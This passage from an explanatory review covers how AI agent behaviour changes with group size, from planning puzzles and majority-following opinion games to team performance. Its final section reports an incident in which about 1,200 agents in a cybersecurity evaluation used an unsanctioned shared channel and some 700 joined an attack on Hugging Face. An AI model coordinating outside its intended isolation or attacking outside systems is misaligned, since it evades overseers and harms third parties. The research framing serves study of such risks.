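| Puzzle | Moves needed for n = 4, 8 and 12 | Legal moves in any state |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 15, 255, 4,095 | At most 3 |
| Checker Jumping | 24, 80, 168 | At most 2 |
| Blocksworld with three stacks | At most 12, 24, 36 | At most 6 |
| Blocksworld with an unlimited table | At most 6, 14, 22 | Up to 12, 56, 132 |

Lawsen describes the number of choices in Blocksworld as growing like n². That is right for an unlimited table, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed only three stacks, which also rules out the policy of putting every block on the table. A different policy works for their arrangement, in which two equal stacks have to be interleaved on the first. We take blocks alternately from the two stacks to build the goal tower on the third, then move the tower one block at a time onto the second stack and again onto the first,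 reversing its order each time. The limits in the table come from this total of 3n moves.

Another complication is that the rules of River Crossing changed with the number of travellers. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

A test in Blocksworld with an unlimited table can separate these influences. Adding blocks that are already in their final positions increases the number of objects without making the shortest solution longer. Rearranging the blocks changes the number of possible moves. For example, 20 blocks in one tower allow a single move, while 20 blocks side by side allow 380. Describing the same blocks in more words lengthens only the prompt.

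*LEAD* (2026) includes a method that keeps the prompt short during a long solution by giving the model only the current state at each step instead of the whole history. It also supplies the best strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting state, which shows whether the model chose the wrong move or updated the state incorrectly.

Comparisons between tasks also need care. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models with an external memory learned to evaluate small graphs of calculations and then handled graphs of 1,000 nodes. The same approach generalized less well to extra disks in Tower of Hanoi, but the output there grows exponentially with the number of disks.

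The number of possible actions doesn't reliably indicate how hard a problem is to solve. Aichmüller and colleagues found that this number hardly changes in Sokoban as the warehouse grows, yet their policies solved none of the larger problems. In Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, a simple policy is to serve the children with gluten allergies first. But the largest problem has 47 million possible actions at the start, and listing them takes up to ten minutes. An agent can therefore run out of time on a large problem even if it has learned a policy that would solve it.

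## From a few interacting agents to many

Objects in a planning problem stay where the agent puts them, but other agents act on their own and respond to what they see. Adding agents therefore changes the conditions in which each one acts. A test with one agent includes no pairs of agents, a test with five includes 10 possible pairs, and a test with a thousand includes 499,500.

A large group can also cross a threshold that a small one can't reach, even if every agent behaves the same way at every group size. Suppose a website can handle 100 requests per second and each agent sends two. Five agents use a tenth of that capacity, but 51 overload the site. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* mentions a real case in which programs competing to download training data for language models took down some small code-hosting websites.

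### A group that follows the majority

Thresholds can also arise from the way agents influence one another. Suppose each of N agents supports either A or B. One agent at a time looks at the others and chooses again. If m is the share of the others who support A minus the share who support B, the agent chooses A with probability

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, they toss a coin, and if it is very large, they always join the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that this formula fitted the choices of nine out of ten language models well.

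After many updates, the probability that exactly k agents support B is proportional to

C(N,k) · exp(−2βk(N − k)/(N − 1)).

This formula resembles the one for the number of smokers under the friendship rule. Under that rule, each mixed pair reduced a world's weight by a fixed factor, so large groups became uniform. Here the effect of each mixed pair shrinks as the group grows, because agents respond to the share of agents who hold an opinion rather than the number. The table shows the formula's predictions.

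| β | Average majority, 5 agents | Average majority, 1,000 agents | Chance of unanimity, 5 agents | Chance of unanimity, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81% | 53% | 0.34 | Practically 0 |
| 1.2 | 88% | 83% | 0.58 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 97% | 98% | 0.90 | 3 in a billion |
| 4 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0.998 | 0.71 |

Groups of five behave similarly with β = 0.8 and β = 1.2, but groups of a thousand do not. In a large group, a majority lasts only if agents respond to it strongly enough to renew it. If m is 0.1, agents with β = 0.8 move m towards tanh(0.08), or about 0.08, so the majority shrinks. With β = 1.2, m moves towards 0.119 and the majority grows. The change at β = 1 is a phase transition like the one in Poole and colleagues' village fair. It is hard to see with five agents because chance alone gives them a clear majority most of the time, and they can never split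 more evenly than three to two.

Unanimity has a different threshold, which rises with the number of agents. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 0.018 for β = 2. Five agents with β = 2 usually all agree, while a thousand settle at about 21 dissenters. To keep the expected number of dissenters below about one, β must exceed ½ ln N. For β = 2, this limits the group to about 55 agents.

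### Where language models stop agreeing

De Marzo and colleagues ran this game with language models. Each model received a list of all the other agents' random names and current opinions, and replied with the opinion it supported. The opinions were meaningless letters, so there was no reason to prefer either. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A group of 150 agents based on Llama 3 70B failed to agree, but a subgroup of 25 agreed quickly.

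For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, while the value needed for unanimity rose. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the two are equal. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the value needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined. Measurements of how long groups took to agree support these estimates, but the evidence for large groups is limited. GPT-4 Turbo had three runs with 500 agents and only one with 1,000.

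*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) investigates why β falls. All the models tested followed a strong majority reliably at every group size, but some followed a weak majority less reliably when the list of opinions was longer. GPT-4o's decline disappeared when Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from reading the list. However, GPT-4o could tell which opinion was more common at every size tested when asked only that. It seems able to count the opinions but does not do so reliably when choosing one.

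Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, showed no decline, so Itkin gives them an infinite critical size. Itkin's standard is weaker than that of De Marzo and colleagues because it requires only a lasting majority (β above 1). DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. By the formula, a thousand such agents would keep a majority of about 97%, but groups of more than about 45 would rarely be unanimous. Whether DeepSeek agents have a critical size therefore depends on whether their users need a majority or complete agreement.

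### When the average is enough

Large groups are sometimes easier to predict than small ones. Suppose each agent responds only to the group's average, such as the share of agents who are working, and each then decides independently. If each works with probability 0.5, the actual share varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

0.5 / √N,

which is 0.22 for five agents, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. A mean-field model ignores this variation and calculates only how the average changes from one step to the next. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so 100 times as many agents make it ten times smaller.

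This result requires that all agents perceive the same average and that the others affect them only through it. Given that average, their random variations must be independent. They must also follow the same response rule at every group size, which GPT-4o did not do in the opinion game. Small errors must not grow from step to step, but they do in the majority model when β is above 1 and the group is evenly divided. The mean-field model then correctly predicts the size of the eventual majority, but which opinion wins depends on chance.

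The error can stop shrinking if agents perceive the average differently. If every agent in a community receives the same slightly wrong figure, adding agents to it doesn't help. Ten communities of 1,000 agents then have about the same error as ten communities of 100, and only adding communities would reduce it.

Independent misreadings can also cause an error that adding agents does not remove, because agents' responses may not average out even when their misreadings do. Suppose the true average is 0.5 and each agent acts with probability equal to the square of the figure it perceives. If all perceive 0.5, a quarter of them act. If half perceive 0.3 and half perceive 0.7, the share is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29.

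Itkin found both patterns using response curves fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy. When agents misread the average independently, the error in consumption decisions kept falling as the population grew. For decisions about whether to work, where the curve bends more, the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models. In 12 of them, the error averaged out when all agents saw the same figure and persisted when communities saw different ones. Because the simulated agents followed fitted curves, these tests do not show that thousands of language models talking to one another would behave the same way.

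### Random meetings

A mean-field model can also work when agents meet in pairs, provided that every pair is equally likely to meet. In the word-choosing game that Flint and colleagues simulated, an agent's behaviour depends on what it remembers of its last five meetings. There are 1,365 possible memories. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then in a very large population

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i,j),

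where Pₖ(i,j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents whose memories change, and the sum adds those that arrive at memory k.

In small populations, an early run of luck can establish either word. In large ones, luck averages out and the population settles on the same word every time. The population size needed for this ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A group large enough for one test may therefore be too small for another, even within one game.

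Large populations don't always settle on one word, either. As Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more" grew beyond a certain size, fewer of them reached agreement. The equation gives stable mixtures of both words in these cases. It can therefore identify such failures without simulating thousands of agents, as long as the measured response rule is accurate and meetings are random. Meetings aren't random in a network where agents repeatedly meet the same few neighbours.

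### How many agents can overturn a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of game, used language models directly. Agents in populations of 24 chose from ten letters, scoring 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They did not know that they belonged to a population. All the populations of 24 settled on a shared letter, as did populations of up to 200.

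The agents also developed preferences that they did not have alone. Choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By the third meeting they chose it 56.3% of the time, and populations tended to settle on M. The agents also responded differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. A test of an agent's first choice cannot reveal this asymmetry, because it affects only agents with a history.

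Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, and depended partly on which letter was established. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

These percentages are hard to apply to larger groups. The Llama 3 population had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. One committed agent might also be enough among 1,000, or it might take 20. *Indirect tipping* (2026) varied population size and found that the required share can rise or fall as the population grows before it settles at a constant value. Once a population is large enough for the share to have settled, the share found there also applies to larger ones.

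In other systems, the required share keeps changing over the sizes tested. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial markets in which some agents were manipulative. In the main scenario, the share of harmful agents needed for a collapse fell as the society grew, but the number needed rose. Extrapolating the share from a small society would therefore overestimate how many harmful agents a large one can withstand, while extrapolating the number would underestimate it. The same pattern appeared when the agents followed fixed rules instead of using language models. In another scenario, no share tested caused a collapse within 30 days.

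### When a larger team helps

The agents in these games have no task beyond matching one another or trading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied teams with a shared task. It compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, giving single agents and teams the same total computation. Across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied very widely.

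On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents, because different agents could study regulations, company filings and operations in parallel. On a Minecraft crafting task, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams divided this work into artificial subtasks and used much of their computation on messages.

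Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they checked separately. However, the corresponding term in their regression is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

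The best team size differed between models. With teams of one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues estimate that the total number of turns grows as

2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724,

or about 157 turns for ten agents. For 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 400,000. There is little reason to trust it that far, since it was fitted to averages for a few team designs. Teams of three already needed between 11 and 26 turns depending on their design, so the exponent partly reflects how the teams were organised.

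*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building software in teams used the fewest tokens each when the team had about eight agents. In larger teams, both total tokens and tokens per agent rose. A team can use few tokens per agent without producing good software.

More agents may also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, averaging n agents is as informative as averaging

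n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, five agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, but a thousand are worth only 9.9. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a two-parameter law for estimating this effective number from a small pilot. One of the parameters indicates whether the number has a ceiling or keeps rising as the team grows. The estimate still assumes that the pattern in the pilot continues, although interaction in a larger group may change the correlation.

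Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested how interaction affects the diversity of agents' opinions by comparing each group with the same agents working alone. Opinions varied less in the group in 98 of 108 runs. Agents working alone also lost 44% of their variance on average, so without the solo runs, all of the loss in the groups would have seemed to come from interaction.

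### Incentives that change with the group

Agents with separate goals add another complication, because they can do much worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users who could each ask their assistant to act selfishly or for the common good, and who tended to copy users with higher scores. In a game about funding a public good, the users eventually achieved 65% of the possible welfare in groups of 4, but only 4% in groups of 64. Between the same group sizes, the figure fell from 57% to 23% in a game about preventing a disaster and from 91% to 15% in one about a shared resource.

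One likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn high scores and attract imitators. If half of all agents are cooperative, this happens in one in 16 random groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64.

The incentives change as well. In the public-good game, an agent that contributes one point gets back 2/n, a net loss of 0.5 points among four agents and 0.97 among 64. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of having more agents. The change may still be realistic, since people in larger populations often benefit less from their own contributions to a public good.

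### More people around one agent

Several evaluations from 2026 vary the number of people an agent serves. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice assistants that several people use at once. Proprietary assistants' task completion rates were 20% to 29% lower, in relative terms, for groups of four to seven people than for groups of two or three. The benchmark varied background noise and follow-up requests separately, so neither explains the difference.

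*Org-Agent* (2026) measured how much performance fell with each additional user. A standard agent based on GPT-4o-mini lost 1.75 points per user when managing a queue and 4.58 when arranging meetings. A system designed for organisations, using the same model, lost 0.35 and 1.67 points on the same tasks. These rates can't hold for long, because at 4.58 points per user even a perfect score would reach zero after 22 more users. But they show that system design affects how quickly performance falls, even with the same model.

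Testing two group sizes is not always enough to find a trend. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of three and five agents discussed a logic puzzle and finished with almost identical average scores, 0.789 and 0.798. These scores are compatible with no effect of size, a slow improvement, or a decline that begins at ten agents.

Other studies compare one agent with a team but do not establish how the difference depends on the team's size. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of cooperative agents usually did worse on safety goals than the same model alone, and the gap did not appear to narrow with more capable models. A major cause was that each agent kept to its own part of the task, so no agent took responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a written safety specification most reliably brought teams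 back to the level of a single agent. These results do not show whether one safety lead would be enough for a thousand agents.

Large groups of language-model agents are rarely tested, partly because of the cost. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that a team of Claude Opus 5 agents serving several users processes about 3.4 billion tokens in one run of its 74 scenarios. Researchers can simulate much larger groups by replacing the models with measured response rules or prewritten strategies, but they then have to assume that agents would behave the same way in a larger group.

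### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The number of agents in an evaluation can also differ from the number its designers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments had used an unsanctioned shared channel. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

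The evaluation assumed that each agent worked in a separate world, but about 1,200 agents were working in a connected one. This can matter even if each agent is no more capable than before. Suppose an isolated agent has a 0.001 probability of finding a way to cheat. Among 1,200 isolated agents, we would expect about one to find it. If the agents can share what they learn, the probability that the method becomes available to all of them is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 0.70.

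These probabilities are only an illustration, and we can't infer the real ones from the incident. It shows that a connected group of this size can coordinate an attack. Without comparable runs of 10 or 100 connected agents, we can't tell whether a much smaller group would have done the same, or how the share that joined depends on n.
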